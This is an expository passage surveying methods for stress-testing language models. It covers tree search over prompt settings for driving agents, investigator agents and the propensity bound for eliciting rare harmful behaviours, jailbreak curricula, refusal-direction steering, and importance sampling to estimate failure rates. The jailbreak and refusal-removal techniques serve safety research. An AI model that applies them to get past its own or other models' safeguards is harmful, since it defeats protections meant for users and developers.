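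Because each reward is a difference between two scores, the rewards along a path add up to the score of its last setting. In one tree for Llama, the five answers to the conservative prompt without worked examples split 2, 2, 1, for an action diversity of 0.88. After shuffling, all five answers agreed, and removing the lane details as well produced four different actions. The rewards for these steps add up to 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.94 = 0.94. If the path had ended after the shuffle, the total would have been zero, even though the path had passed through a very inconsistent setting.

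If later rewards count in full and every pass runs to the depth limit, the search therefore favours paths that end in a bad setting over paths that visit many bad settings. With a limit of seven changes, a path can end in only eight settings. Each combines one of the two driving styles with one remaining kind of reading out of four, and all eight have the examples removed, errors added and the order shuffled.

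### Whether the search concentrated on bad settings

Chakraborty and colleagues built search trees for three small open models: Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Dolphin 3.0 (8 billion) and Qwen 3 (8 billion, with extended reasoning switched off). They left out DeepSeek-R1 because it was too slow. They recorded ten drives, selected 20 moments whose descriptions were as dissimilar as possible, and ran three searches of different sizes on each. The exhaustive search made 1,000 passes and reached nearly all 240 settings. The deep search made 64 passes of up to seven changes, and the shallow search made 100 passes of up to five. These two searches each reached about 60 settings.

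The main result is the share of visited settings in which the five answers included at least three different actions:

| Score and search | Llama | Dolphin | Qwen | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, exhaustive | 61% | 53% | 24% | 46% |
| Entropy, deep | 64% | 54% | 18% | 45% |
| Entropy, shallow | 61% | 51% | 27% | 47% |
| Action diversity, exhaustive | 60% | 52% | 24% | 45% |
| Action diversity, deep | 63% | 51% | 20% | 45% |
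| Action diversity, shallow | 61% | 49% | 20% | 43% |

Searches that used the simulator's reward gave similar rates, between 60% and 63% for Llama and between 18% and 21% for Qwen.

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that a partial search is efficient and characterizes a model about as well as an exhaustive one. The figures support part of this, since 60 settings are enough to estimate roughly how often Qwen's answers vary in a given scene.

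But a search is supposed to find inconsistent settings more often than random picking would, and the guided searches found them at about the same rate. If a tester picked 60 of the 240 settings at random, the expected share of inconsistent ones would equal the exhaustive rate. For Qwen, which has the fewest inconsistent settings, that is about 14 in 60. The shallow search guided by entropy found 17 and the deep one found 10, while a perfect search could have found about 55. The table therefore contains little sign that the guidance worked, and a random sample would have described the model just as well.

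The effect of guidance might not show up in these figures for several reasons. The search maximizes the score, not the number of settings with three or more actions, so it could have found the worst setting early without raising the share. Also, 64 or 100 passes is small for a tree with thousands of paths, and the search uses many of those passes to explore. The reward may contribute too, since it ignores bad settings in the middle of a path. For Llama, guidance could add little because most settings were inconsistent.

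In a later version of the paper, Chakraborty and colleagues run a better test by comparing the tree search on Qwen with two random searches. One picks settings at random from the list of 240, and the other builds a tree but chooses every change at random. Each search visits about 120 settings per scene, which is about half the list. Random picking from the list should therefore find about half of the inconsistent settings, so no search can find more than about twice as many.

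Compared with the partial searches, the exhaustive search also found more settings where the model is nearly consistent but its usual decision differs from the one it makes in other settings.

Searching only part of the space would save little money. Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that trying every setting in 20 scenes with Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, would have cost $95 in September 2025, or less than $5 per scene. Guiding the search would matter more with a longer list of changes, since eight more on-off changes would raise the number of settings from 240 to 61,440.

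### What the trees revealed about the models

In the exhaustive results, Qwen was the steadiest of the three models, but its steadiness depended on the scene. Its decisions varied most when another vehicle was merging close by, sometimes moving left to make room and sometimes decelerating. In that scene, removing the positions or speeds made its decisions more varied, while adding errors to the readings tended to make them less varied. When its car was in the rightmost lane with another vehicle ahead to the left, it decelerated under every setting.

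Chakraborty and colleagues then tested whether the trees' results apply to new scenes. At each new moment, their program found the tree with the most similar scene description and used that tree's most and least consistent settings. Over about 55 moments from five drives, the choice between these settings clearly changed how much Qwen's answers varied. The effect was weaker for Llama and Dolphin, which were inconsistent under most settings anyway.

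They also tried to predict uncertain moments. The program took the five most consistent settings from the most similar tree and raised an alert if even these had produced varied answers. The experimenters then sampled the target model at the new moment under the same settings and counted the moment as uncertain if they saw three or more different actions. They measured success by the chance that an uncertain moment gets a higher alert score than a calm one, where 50% is guessing. With trees grown using entropy, the results were:

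| Model | Exhaustive | Deep | Shallow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 63% | 45% | 88% |
| Dolphin | 56% | 73% | 67% |
| Qwen | 85% | 69% | 73% |

A quarter of the data is unlikely to predict Llama's behaviour much better than all of it. The samples were small, and Llama was uncertain in 82% to 91% of its moments. The deep search raised a false alarm at every calm moment, but the published percentages are consistent with a test that had only three calm moments out of 33. When the trees were grown using action diversity, the deep search did best for Qwen, at 87%, and the exhaustive search fell to 70%. Some prediction seems possible for Qwen, but the results are too noisy to rank the searches.

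### Inconsistency is not a crash

A model that gives five differing answers could still drive well, because moving left and decelerating may both be safe responses to a merging car. An unsafe model can also be perfectly consistent, since one that always accelerates into the car ahead has an entropy of zero.

Llama's tree for one safety-critical scene contains an example of this. With the aggressive prompt, small errors in the readings, and no positions, accelerations or lane details, Llama accelerated five times out of five. With the conservative prompt, no worked examples and a shuffled description, it decelerated five times out of five. Both settings get the best possible score, even though they led to opposite decisions and the model had almost no information about where the other cars were when it accelerated.

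The score also depends on the sampling temperature. In the 60 settings with neither errors nor shuffling, the five prompts are identical, so a temperature near 0 would make the answers agree almost every time. The entropy would fall to about zero, but the car wouldn't drive any more safely.

The best evidence on whether inconsistency predicts worse driving comes from closed-loop tests, in which the model's decisions move the car. Over ten drives with Qwen, the experimenters chose a prompt setting at each step from the most similar tree. When they chose by entropy, a measure of inconsistency, the settings labelled good and bad led to no clear difference in driving reward, though inconsistency may still be a useful warning.

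Settings rated as desirable using the simulator's reward made Qwen drive fast, which earned a high reward at each step but also led to crashes. The score is based only on the next step, so a car accelerating toward a collision can score well until the step in which it hits something. Settings rated as undesirable did not reliably cause crashes either. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this to having only 20 trees, which may not resemble the new scenes closely enough.

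The simulator tracks the distance between the cars, so a tester could get a more direct score by running it a few seconds ahead and using the smallest gap as a miss distance.

Preliminary tests in two other simulators used only Qwen. In the first, Qwen chose the velocity of a robot that had to cross a space with 20 moving people, so the score was the average distance between the five velocities it chose. Under many settings, the robot headed away from its goal or toward a person, or exceeded its speed limit. In the second, Qwen fired the thrusters of a lunar lander in random wind, and the score was the simulator's reward. In the one scene reported, removing the lander's position from the input consistently led to poor results, as expected for a task that requires landing at a particular spot.

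### The missing likelihood term

*Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026) cites this work as evidence that AST adapts to new kinds of AI system. The cited work keeps AST's tree search, but its reward has no likelihood term. A setting that loses one kind of reading can earn the same reward as one that loses three, so the search doesn't look for the most likely failure. Chakraborty and colleagues note that a tester could add a penalty for failures of reliable sensors.

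*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) also concerns a system that takes all its inputs at once and gives no feedback between steps, but its search uses both a likelihood and a miss distance.

Adding a likelihood would be easier here than for most text, because engineers can measure how often a sensor fails, but nobody knows the probability of a particular user's prompt. If each kind of reading were missing 1% of the time, independently of the others, losing one particular kind would be nearly 10,000 times as likely as losing that kind and two others. The developer chooses the driving style, the worked examples and the order of the details, so a tester could fix those and try all 15 combinations of readings. Weighting the crash rate under each combination by that combination's probability would then give an estimate of the failure probability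 for that scene, without any search.

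## Investigator agents and propensity bounds

For the driving models, testers could list every allowed change to the prompt in advance. Nobody can write such a list for a chatbot, but a tester often knows which failure to look for and can work backward to the prompts that cause it. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained attacker models, which they called investigators, to do this. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab where several of these researchers work, then developed the propensity bound, a reward for finding behaviours so rare that ordinary sampling hardly ever produces them.

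### Working backward from an answer

In the simplest version of the task, the failure is one exact text $y$, and the investigator has to write a prompt $x$ that makes the target model answer with $y$. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the prompt and $p(y\mid x)$ the probability that the target gives this answer. Bayes' rule then gives the distribution of prompts given the answer:

$$p(x\mid y)=\frac{p(x)\,p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}.$$

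The prompt with the highest probability under this distribution is the most likely cause of $y$, which is close to what AST searches for. Sampling from the distribution would also find other likely causes. Nobody can compute $p(y)$, because it is a sum over all possible prompts, so Li and colleagues trained the investigator to approximate the distribution in three steps.

In the first step, the experimenters took prompts from an existing dataset, recorded the target's answer to each, and trained the investigator as a reverse model that predicts the prompt from the answer. With unlimited data, this step alone would give the right distribution, using the distribution of the dataset's prompts as $p(x)$. But harmful answers are scarce in such data, so the investigator has to extrapolate to them.

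In the second step, preference learning, the investigator writes several prompts for the same $y$, and training favours those that give $y$ a higher probability. The target doesn't have to produce $y$, because its token probabilities give $p(y\mid x)$ directly. A prompt that gives $y$ a one-in-a-billion chance is preferred to one that gives it a one-in-a-trillion chance, although neither is likely to produce $y$ in a test. The log-probability therefore guides the search as miss distance does for aircraft.

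Preference learning sometimes collapsed onto prompts that simply asked the target to repeat the text. The third step trains further investigators with a reward for new kinds of prompt,

$$\log p(y\mid x)-\lambda\log \pi_{\text{prev}}(x\mid y),$$

where $\pi_{\text{prev}}$ is a weighted average of the earlier investigators. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5. A request to repeat the text might give $y$ a log-probability of −1 and have a log-probability of −5 under the earlier investigators, for a reward of −1 + 2.5 = 1.5. An unfamiliar prompt with values of −3 and −40 gets −3 + 20 = 17, so it wins despite being less effective. The procedure is a form of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which builds a solution as a weighted average of simpler ones.

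The full objective has a weight $\beta_1$ on diversity and a weight $\beta_2$ on fluency, measured by the target's own probability for the prompt, as in ASTPrompter. The ideal investigator writes prompts in proportion to

$$p(y\mid x)^{1/\beta_1}\,p(x)^{\beta_2/\beta_1}.$$

If both weights are 1, this is Bayes' rule. In a test on web text, Li and colleagues set the weights to 0.6 and 0.1, which makes the exponent on $p(x)$ one sixth. The preference for likely prompts is therefore weak. If two prompts were equally effective but one was a million times as likely as the other, it would appear only ten times as often.

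### How often the investigators succeeded

In the web-text test, preference learning made the investigator's prompts more effective than the reverse model's but cut their entropy from 0.90 to 0.40. Combining four rounds of the third step raised entropy to 1.43. The average prompt was then less effective than after preference learning alone, but the best of several prompts was more effective.

The other tests used the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B as the target. The investigator had 25 attempts at each case:

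| Failure sought | Cases | Reverse model | After preference learning | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with a harmful request | 50 | 42% | 98% | 98% |
| Supporting a common misconception | 3,600 | 81.7% | 83.7% | 85.2% |
| Showing a trait from a psychiatric manual | 3,804 | 75.5% | 80.6% | 80.7% |

The investigator succeeded 98.8% of the time on 574 exact harmful sentences. GCG, an earlier method that searches for effective strings of tokens, had scored 57%, but against an older Llama model and on different test data. Another existing method had already reached 100% on the harmful requests.

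For misconceptions and psychiatric traits, the reverse model did nearly as well as the full method. The percentages are high partly because each case gets 25 attempts. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of about 7% per attempt would be enough to succeed on 85% of cases.

Some of the investigator's successes may also not be real failures by the target. In one example, the investigator had to make the target support the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. It wrote a first-person account of being bitten, and the target continued the account. That looks more like joining in a story than holding a false belief. The judge for these tests was the same Llama model as the target.

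### Deriving the propensity bound

Many different answers can show a behaviour such as encouraging self-harm. Li and colleagues handled such cases by first finding one answer that the judge accepts and then searching for prompts that produce it. This ignores every other answer that shows the behaviour. Sampling answers and averaging the judge's scores would count them all, but if the behaviour appears once in 10,000 answers, 100 samples will miss it 99% of the time, so the reward will be zero for nearly every prompt.

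Transluce's solution, introduced in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025), was to sample from a modified target that shows the behaviour more readily. The reward then corrects for how likely each answer would have been under the original target, as *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi et al., 2026) explains.

Let $u(y)$ be the judge's score for an answer, from 0 to 1, and $q(y\mid x)$ the probability of that answer under the modified target, which serves as the proposal distribution. The quantity of interest is the original target's expected score,

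$$U(x)=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,u(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\,u(y)\right].$$

The second form multiplies and divides each term by $q$, the same reweighting that importance sampling uses. Jensen's inequality states that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so

$$\log U(x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\log u(y)+\log p(y\mid x)-\log q(y\mid x)\big].$$

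The right-hand side is the propensity bound. The investigator receives a higher reward for prompts that raise this bound, which can be estimated from a few of the modified target's answers.

### Two prompts that both score zero

Suppose a target can give three answers: a harmless one, a mild failure with a score of 0.5 and a severe failure with a score of 1. With the invented probabilities below, prompt A is 1,000 times as dangerous as prompt B, but 100 ordinary samples from each would probably all be harmless.

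| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the severe failure | 0.0009 | 0.0000009 |
| Probability of the mild failure | 0.0002 | 0.0000002 |
| Expected score | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Chance that 100 samples show no failure | 90% | 99.99% |

If the modified target gives each of the two failures half the time, a severe answer to prompt A contributes log(1 × 0.0009 / 0.5) = −6.32 and a mild one log(0.5 × 0.0002 / 0.5) = −8.52. Their average is −7.42, which corresponds to an expected score of at least 0.0006. For prompt B, the same calculation gives −14.33, or 0.0000006. Both bounds are below the true values, as required, and their logarithms differ by 6.91, the logarithm of 1,000. Training would therefore favour prompt A.

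The log-probability that Li and colleagues used as a reward is a special case of this bound. If the modified target always gives the severe answer, the bound for prompt A is log 0.0009, the log-probability of that answer.

### When the bound is loose

The gap between the bound and the true value is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $q$ to the ideal proposal, which is the original target's distribution with each answer weighted by its score. For prompt A, the ideal proposal would give the severe answer 90% of the time and the mild one 10%. Every answer would then contribute log 0.001, and the bound would be exact. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) uses the same kind of bound to train language models to reason, and warns that the conditions for closing the gap are unlikely to hold in practice.

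The gap usually grows with the length of the answer, because the divergence adds up over tokens. If the proposal diverges from the ideal by only 0.05 nats per token, the gap after 200 tokens is 10 nats, and the bound is about 22,000 times too low.

A loose bound can also rank prompts wrongly. A third prompt might have a probability of 0.00119 for the severe answer and 0.00002 for the mild one. Its expected score is 0.0012, higher than prompt A's, but its bound under the half-and-half proposal is only 0.0002. The bound is this low because the proposal produces the mild answer half the time, while the prompt rarely leads to it.

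Scores of zero cause a different problem. If the modified target ever gives an answer that scores zero, the logarithm is minus infinity and so is the bound. A tester can replace zeros with a small number such as 0.001, but the result is then a lower bound on the expected altered score. That bound must exceed 0.001 to show that the true expected score is above zero.

The inequality also holds only for the average over the proposal, so an estimate from a few samples can be too high. Estimating from a single severe answer to prompt A would give an expected score of 0.0018, almost twice the true value.

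### A later comparison

Burzyński and colleagues compared the bound with ordinary reinforcement learning and with a new method on the hard task of getting two open-weight models to give detailed instructions for making prohibited substances. They chose cases in which thousands of prompts from an investigator trained without reinforcement learning had all failed. They used a version of the target model that they had trained to stop refusing as the proposal distribution.

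The bound mostly failed when each investigator trained on a single behaviour. The success rate was at or near zero in 11 of 12 combinations of target and behaviour, and averaged 10% over three runs in the other. One reason was that the investigator itself often refused to write the prompts. Removing those refusals led to success in only one of three further runs, and giving the investigator four times as many attempts per update did not help.

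Training one investigator on eight behaviours together changed the outcome. These are the success rates on 39 behaviours that it had not trained on:

| Training method | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity bound | 60.0% | 62.8% |
| Curriculum of modified targets | 44.2% | 54.3% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.0% | 56.4% |

The new method, a curriculum, starts with a target that rarely refuses. Each time the investigator becomes good enough, the curriculum restores a little more of the original target's tendency to refuse. This method did best in all 12 single-behaviour tests. In tests with eight behaviours, the easier ones may act as a natural curriculum, which would help explain why ordinary reinforcement learning did so well against gpt-oss-120b.

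The bound can rank two prompts that both seem to fail, but it can't make the investigator write better ones. The quality of its prompts still depends on where the investigator starts and what else it learns from.

### Behaviours and rates

Transluce used the bound to look for behaviours that might appear in ordinary conversations. The lab's summary on *3b1b Talent*, a recruitment page of the mathematics video channel 3Blue1Brown, lists Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 as targets. The investigator agents found previously unknown failures, including models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-looking prompts.

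In July 2026, *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) presented a larger collection of more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour in six open-weight models, with over 175,000 transcripts. The researchers used one search that evolves prompts with access to the model's internals and another that generates and tests prompts in bulk. One model suggested self-injury to a user who had asked for a ritual to seal a friendship. Another answered an English question about a moral dilemma in Russian.

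Chowdhury and colleagues measured how often behaviours occurred by sampling many answers to the prompts they had found. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of answers and others in almost all of them. At a rate of 1%, a tester with the right prompt has a 63% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in 100 samples. For failures like these, finding the prompt is the hard part, and the propensity bound matters most while the search is still far from a good prompt.

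The judge needed repeated correction because the searches exploited gaps in its instructions. An early version counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouragement of self-harm. People labelled transcripts from each round of searching, and a language model revised the judge's yes-or-no questions until the judge's verdicts consistently matched the human labels. Any remaining mistakes by the judge also affect the propensity bound, which is a lower bound on the judge's expected score.

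### Where the realism comes from

AST and the propensity bound both add log-probabilities to a reward for failure, but AST uses the log-probability of the disturbance, while the propensity bound uses that of the target's answer given the prompt. A bizarre prompt and a common question receive the same reward if they have the same bound, so something other than this reward has to keep the prompts realistic.

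Transluce trained its investigators to write realistic prompts in natural language. A tester can enforce realism with fixed rules or a judge that rejects implausible prompts. But like OpenAI's validity rules for GPT-Red, such filters don't favour common prompts over rare ones.

For their jailbreak tests, Li and colleagues used data closer to the radar records behind the ACAS X tests. They fitted the reverse model to WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, so before further training it approximated the prompts that real users might have sent to get a given answer. Preference learning then moved the investigator away from that distribution. Its prompts were at most 128 tokens long and mostly readable, but several of those printed in the paper are misspelled commands that few ordinary users would type.

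WildChat may also contain attacks that people wrote. When Li and colleagues replaced it with a synthetic dataset, the investigator still succeeded on every harmful request against Llama 3.1 8B, but its success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it had not trained against, fell from 26% to 0%. Some of the original investigator's ability to attack other models therefore probably came from imitating human attackers.

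The prompts in *WeirdChat* look more natural, though some nudge the model toward the failure. The user who asked for a friendship ritual wanted something visceral and physical. Even for a perfectly natural prompt, the failure rate applies only to that prompt. If one conversation in a million contains such a request and half the answers are harmful, the request accounts for one failure in two million conversations. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about Transluce's work, the speaker says testers also need to know how likely these contexts are in real use. Developers with access to user data can measure this directly. For others, Transluce is building simulated users, which would have to match real users closely for the resulting rates to be informative.

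## Importance sampling: estimating how often a language model fails

The searches described so far look for prompts that make a model fail. A developer who has to decide whether to release the model also needs to know how often it will fail. Chance enters twice, because users send different prompts and the model samples its answer to each one. If $p(x)$ is the probability of prompt $x$, $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$, and $u$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the failure probability is

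$$\sum_x p(x)\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,u(x,y).$$

Researchers have mostly studied variation in either the prompts or the answers, but not both at once. Some draw random prompts, have the model always give its most likely output, and estimate what share of prompts cause a failure. Others fix one prompt and estimate how often the sampled answers fail. If one prompt in a million always causes a failure, a developer can look for what the bad prompts have in common and block them. But if every prompt causes a failure once in a million answers, there are no particular prompts to block, and a test with one answer per prompt will probably find no failures.

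### Correcting for a biased sample

With ordinary sampling, the relative error is roughly one over the square root of the number of failures seen. Estimating a probability of 1 in 10,000 to within about 10% therefore takes around a million samples. Importance sampling needs far fewer because its proposal distribution $q$ produces failures more often. For a fixed prompt, with $x$ left out of the notation, the reweighting behind the propensity bound gives the failure probability as

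$$\mu=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[u(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,u(y)\right].$$

The ratio $p(y)/q(y)$ is the sample's weight. The estimate is right on average if $q$ can produce every failing answer that $p$ can. The propensity bound is only a lower bound because it uses logarithms, which this estimate does not.

Suppose a model can fail in two ways, A and B, with a total probability of 0.0001. Here are two invented proposals that each fail half the time:

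| Answer | Original probability | Balanced proposal | Weight | Lopsided proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure A | 0.00008 | 0.4 | 0.0002 | 0.499 | 0.00016 |
| Failure B | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Harmless | 0.9999 | 0.5 | not needed | 0.5 | not needed |

About 50 of 100 samples from the balanced proposal are failures. Each failure contributes 0.0002 and each harmless sample contributes 0, so the average is about 0.0001, the true failure rate. The relative error is about 10%, so the estimate is as precise as one from a million ordinary samples.

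The lopsided proposal rarely produces B. In 90% of runs of 100 samples, B never appears and the estimate is about 0.00008, which is 20% too low. In most of the other runs, B appears once, which adds 0.0002 and makes the estimate nearly three times the true value. The average over many runs is still right, but a tester usually does only one run.

Effective sample size measures how unequal the weights are:

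$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size of 100 equally weighted samples is 100. If one weight is 100 times as large as each of the other 99, the effective sample size is about 4, because that one sample supplies about half the total weight. Dividing the effective sample size by the number of samples gives the useful share of the samples.

Only the weights of failing samples enter the estimate of $\mu$. Let $r$ be the proposal's failure rate and $e$ the useful share among its failures. The variance formula that Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give then comes to

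$$\text{relative variance}=\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1}{r\,e}-1\right)$$

for $N$ samples. The balanced proposal has $r=0.5$ and $e=1$, which gives the 10% error. For the lopsided proposal $e$ is about 0.05, and the error rises to about 63%.

A tester has to estimate $e$ from the samples, though. In the 90% of runs where B never appears, all the observed weights are equal, so the measured share is 100%. A high effective sample size therefore doesn't guarantee that the proposal covers every way of failing, although a low one is a sign of trouble.

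### Why text makes the weights unstable

For text, the weight is a product with one factor per token:

$$w(y)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{p(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{q(y_t\mid y_{<t})}.$$

Small differences between the two models therefore accumulate. Suppose the logarithms of these ratios vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$. Their sum over $n$ tokens then has variance $n\sigma^2$ and is close to normally distributed, and the useful share of samples is about $e^{-n\sigma^2}$. With $\sigma=0.1$, the two models typically disagree by about 10% on the probability of a token. The useful share is then 37% at 100 tokens but only 0.005% at 1,000, or about one useful sample in 22,000.

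Real ratios are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. It also assumes that the models differ throughout the text. If they differ only in the first 20 tokens, every later ratio is 1, and a longer answer does not make the problem worse.

### Estimates over random prompts

Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a very simple form of the question about random prompts in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They drew each token of a prompt independently from a known distribution, such as English words or hexadecimal characters, and estimated how often the model's most likely next token was one particular rare token. Both of their importance sampling estimators search for prompts that raise this token's logit, the raw score that a model converts into a probability.

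The simpler estimator samples the token at each position in the prompt independently, but with changed probabilities. It uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at a position would raise the target logit. It then multiplies the token's original probability by $e^{s/T}$, where $s$ is the estimated effect and $T$ controls how strongly the sampling favours tokens that raise the logit. The effects depend on the rest of the prompt, so the procedure alternates between sampling prompts and re-estimating the effects. It can miss cases where the logit depends on a combination of tokens, such as when it is high only if the last two tokens match.

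The other estimator allows for combinations by scoring the whole prompt. Its proposal is

$$q(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{M(x)/T},$$

where $M(x)$ is the target logit. This has the same form as the best attacker under a divergence penalty, with the logit as the reward. Nobody can sample from it directly, so the estimator takes a random walk through prompts. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient there to suggest a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit prompts in proportion to $q$.

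Wu and Hilton tested the estimators on models with one, two and four layers. They ran about 4.3 billion random prompts per model and distribution to learn the true probabilities, then picked target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use 65,536 model calls, too few for most of these tokens to turn up even once in ordinary sampling. The importance sampling estimators tended to beat methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations, and both beat ordinary sampling.

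In this setting, unlike in chatbot testing, the probability of every prompt is known exactly, and the target logit shows how close each prompt came to producing the rare token. Even so, the estimators depend on finding prompts that produce the token, and a search that finds none gives an estimate of zero.

### Ten thousand answers to the same question

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, kept the prompt fixed. They took 313 plainly worded harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test set, and put them to five models with safety training. They compared a single answer, made by always choosing the most likely token, with 10,000 answers sampled at a temperature of 1. These are the shares of requests that drew at least one harmful answer:

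| Model | Single answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples can change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but more after about 1,000 samples per request.

The judge's mistakes matter much more in the right-hand column. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even for a model that never failed. The 74.0% is therefore less certain than it looks, though Angell and colleagues print one Llama answer that starts to explain how to make a fake passport.

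### Steered models as proposals

To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues built a less safe version of each target model without retraining it. They averaged the model's internal activations over 128 harmful prompts and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in activation space associated with refusing. Removing part of this direction while the model writes makes it refuse less often. This technique is also called activation steering.

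Stronger steering produces more failures but moves the proposal further from the target, so the weights become more unequal. Angell and colleagues used two adjustments to limit this. They mixed the steered model's token probabilities with the target's, which caps each token's ratio. If the target supplies half the mixture, for example, no ratio can exceed 2. They also used the steered model for only the opening tokens and the target for the rest, where every ratio is 1.

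The cross-entropy method, an established technique for rare events, then chose the steering strength, the mixture and the switching point. The experimenters sampled answers under many random settings $\phi$ and chose the one that maximised

$$\sum_i w(y_i)\,u(y_i)\,\log q_\phi(y_i).$$

Only failing answers count in this sum, each in proportion to its weight. The winning setting is the one most likely to produce the failures the original model would produce. Angell and colleagues chose it using a tenth of the requests, then applied it to all of them.

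With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. It also worked for estimating rates of sycophancy and made-up facts, using 20 leading but harmless questions for each. It helped most with sycophancy, the rarer of the two.

The reference values limit what this comparison can show. If the true probability of failure is 1 in 10,000, 10,000 ordinary samples contain no failure 37% of the time, and the plotted comparison left out requests with no observed failure. The method also gives much smaller estimates, down to $5\times10^{-12}$ for one request to Phi-4, but the experiment does not check them.

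Angell and colleagues then had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests 25 times each without trying to make them more effective. Rewording often changed the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimate rose from about one in a million to 19%. Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such jumps, but ordinary sampling confirmed the pattern. For 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B answered the original wording and the worst rewording 100 times each. At least one answer was harmful for 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the worst rewordings.

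An accurate estimate for one prompt is therefore of little use for a slightly different one. But estimates for a sample of prompts can be used to calculate the chance that new prompts from the same source include a very risky one. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of prompts whose failure probability is at most $\tau$, the chance that $n$ new prompts include at least one above $\tau$ is $1-F(\tau)^n$. If one prompt in 1,000 is that risky, the chance that 1,000 new prompts include at least one is 63%.

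Predictions made this way from 30% of the rewordings matched the other 70% well. But Angell and colleagues split the rewordings at random, so most requests probably had rewordings in both parts. Predicting the risk of new requests would be harder.

### Iterative Unalignment

Steering needs example texts to find the direction and failing samples to choose the settings. A tester may have neither for a failure that nobody has seen yet. Iterative Unalignment, which Yang and colleagues released in September 2026, instead uses a surrogate. This is a number that the tester can compute for any text and that tends to rise as the failure becomes more likely. The surrogate only guides the search, and a separate yes-or-no test defines the failure.

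The proposal is a copy of the target model with a small set of extra trainable weights. Training works like this:

1. Sample 128 texts from the copy.
2. Adjust its weights to raise the average of $S(y)-\lambda R(y)$. $S$ is the surrogate, and $R$ adds up, over all positions in the text, the divergence between the copy's next-token probabilities and the target's.
3. Compute the useful share of the samples. If it is below a set level, increase $\lambda$, and if it is above, decrease $\lambda$.
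4. Repeat 300 times, then freeze the copy and estimate the probability from new samples.

The objective resembles that of an attack generator, but the training changes how the model answers instead of which prompts it gets. Step 3 keeps the weights stable. If $\lambda$ is too small, the copy settles on a few ways of producing the event and the estimate comes out too low, as with the lopsided proposal. If it is too large, the event stays too rare to see. The procedure first aims for a useful share of only 0.5% over all samples, since any proposal that makes a rare event common must differ greatly from the target. Once a tenth of the samples show the event, the procedure measures the useful share over those samples alone and aims for 10%.

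Yang and colleagues mostly tested whether a particular token, or word fragment, appears in a short continuation of "Once upon a time". Their surrogate is the token's average log-probability across all positions, which gives a signal even if the token never appears. For an agent that might delete important data, they suggest a surrogate that rewards any delete command. A surrogate that is too broad wastes samples on harmless text, but one that misses some ways of failing is worse, because those failures stay rare under the proposal and get very large weights when they appear.

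The events were kept simple so that their true probability would be easy to measure. At each position in an ordinary run, the target model assigns some probability to the token even when it picks another. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate, and even runs where the token never appears contribute to it. About a million runs were enough to estimate a probability of four in a billion to within about 1%.

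The table shows some results for GPT-2 Small. Each sample count is the number of samples a method needed for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true value. The last column also includes the computing time for training.

| Event | Probability | Ordinary samples | Samples after training | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token within 50 (average of ten events) | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949× |
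| Three given words in order | $1.25\times10^{-6}$ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35× |
| The same words in any order | $3.72\times10^{-6}$ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11× |
| Three very common words in order | 0.0026 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017× |

For single tokens in this range of rarity, the overall gain stayed above 800 at every accuracy level shown and every length tested, up to 50 tokens. The method covered events as rare as one in a billion. With 128 samples after training, 95% of estimates for the rarest events were off by a factor of at most about 15.

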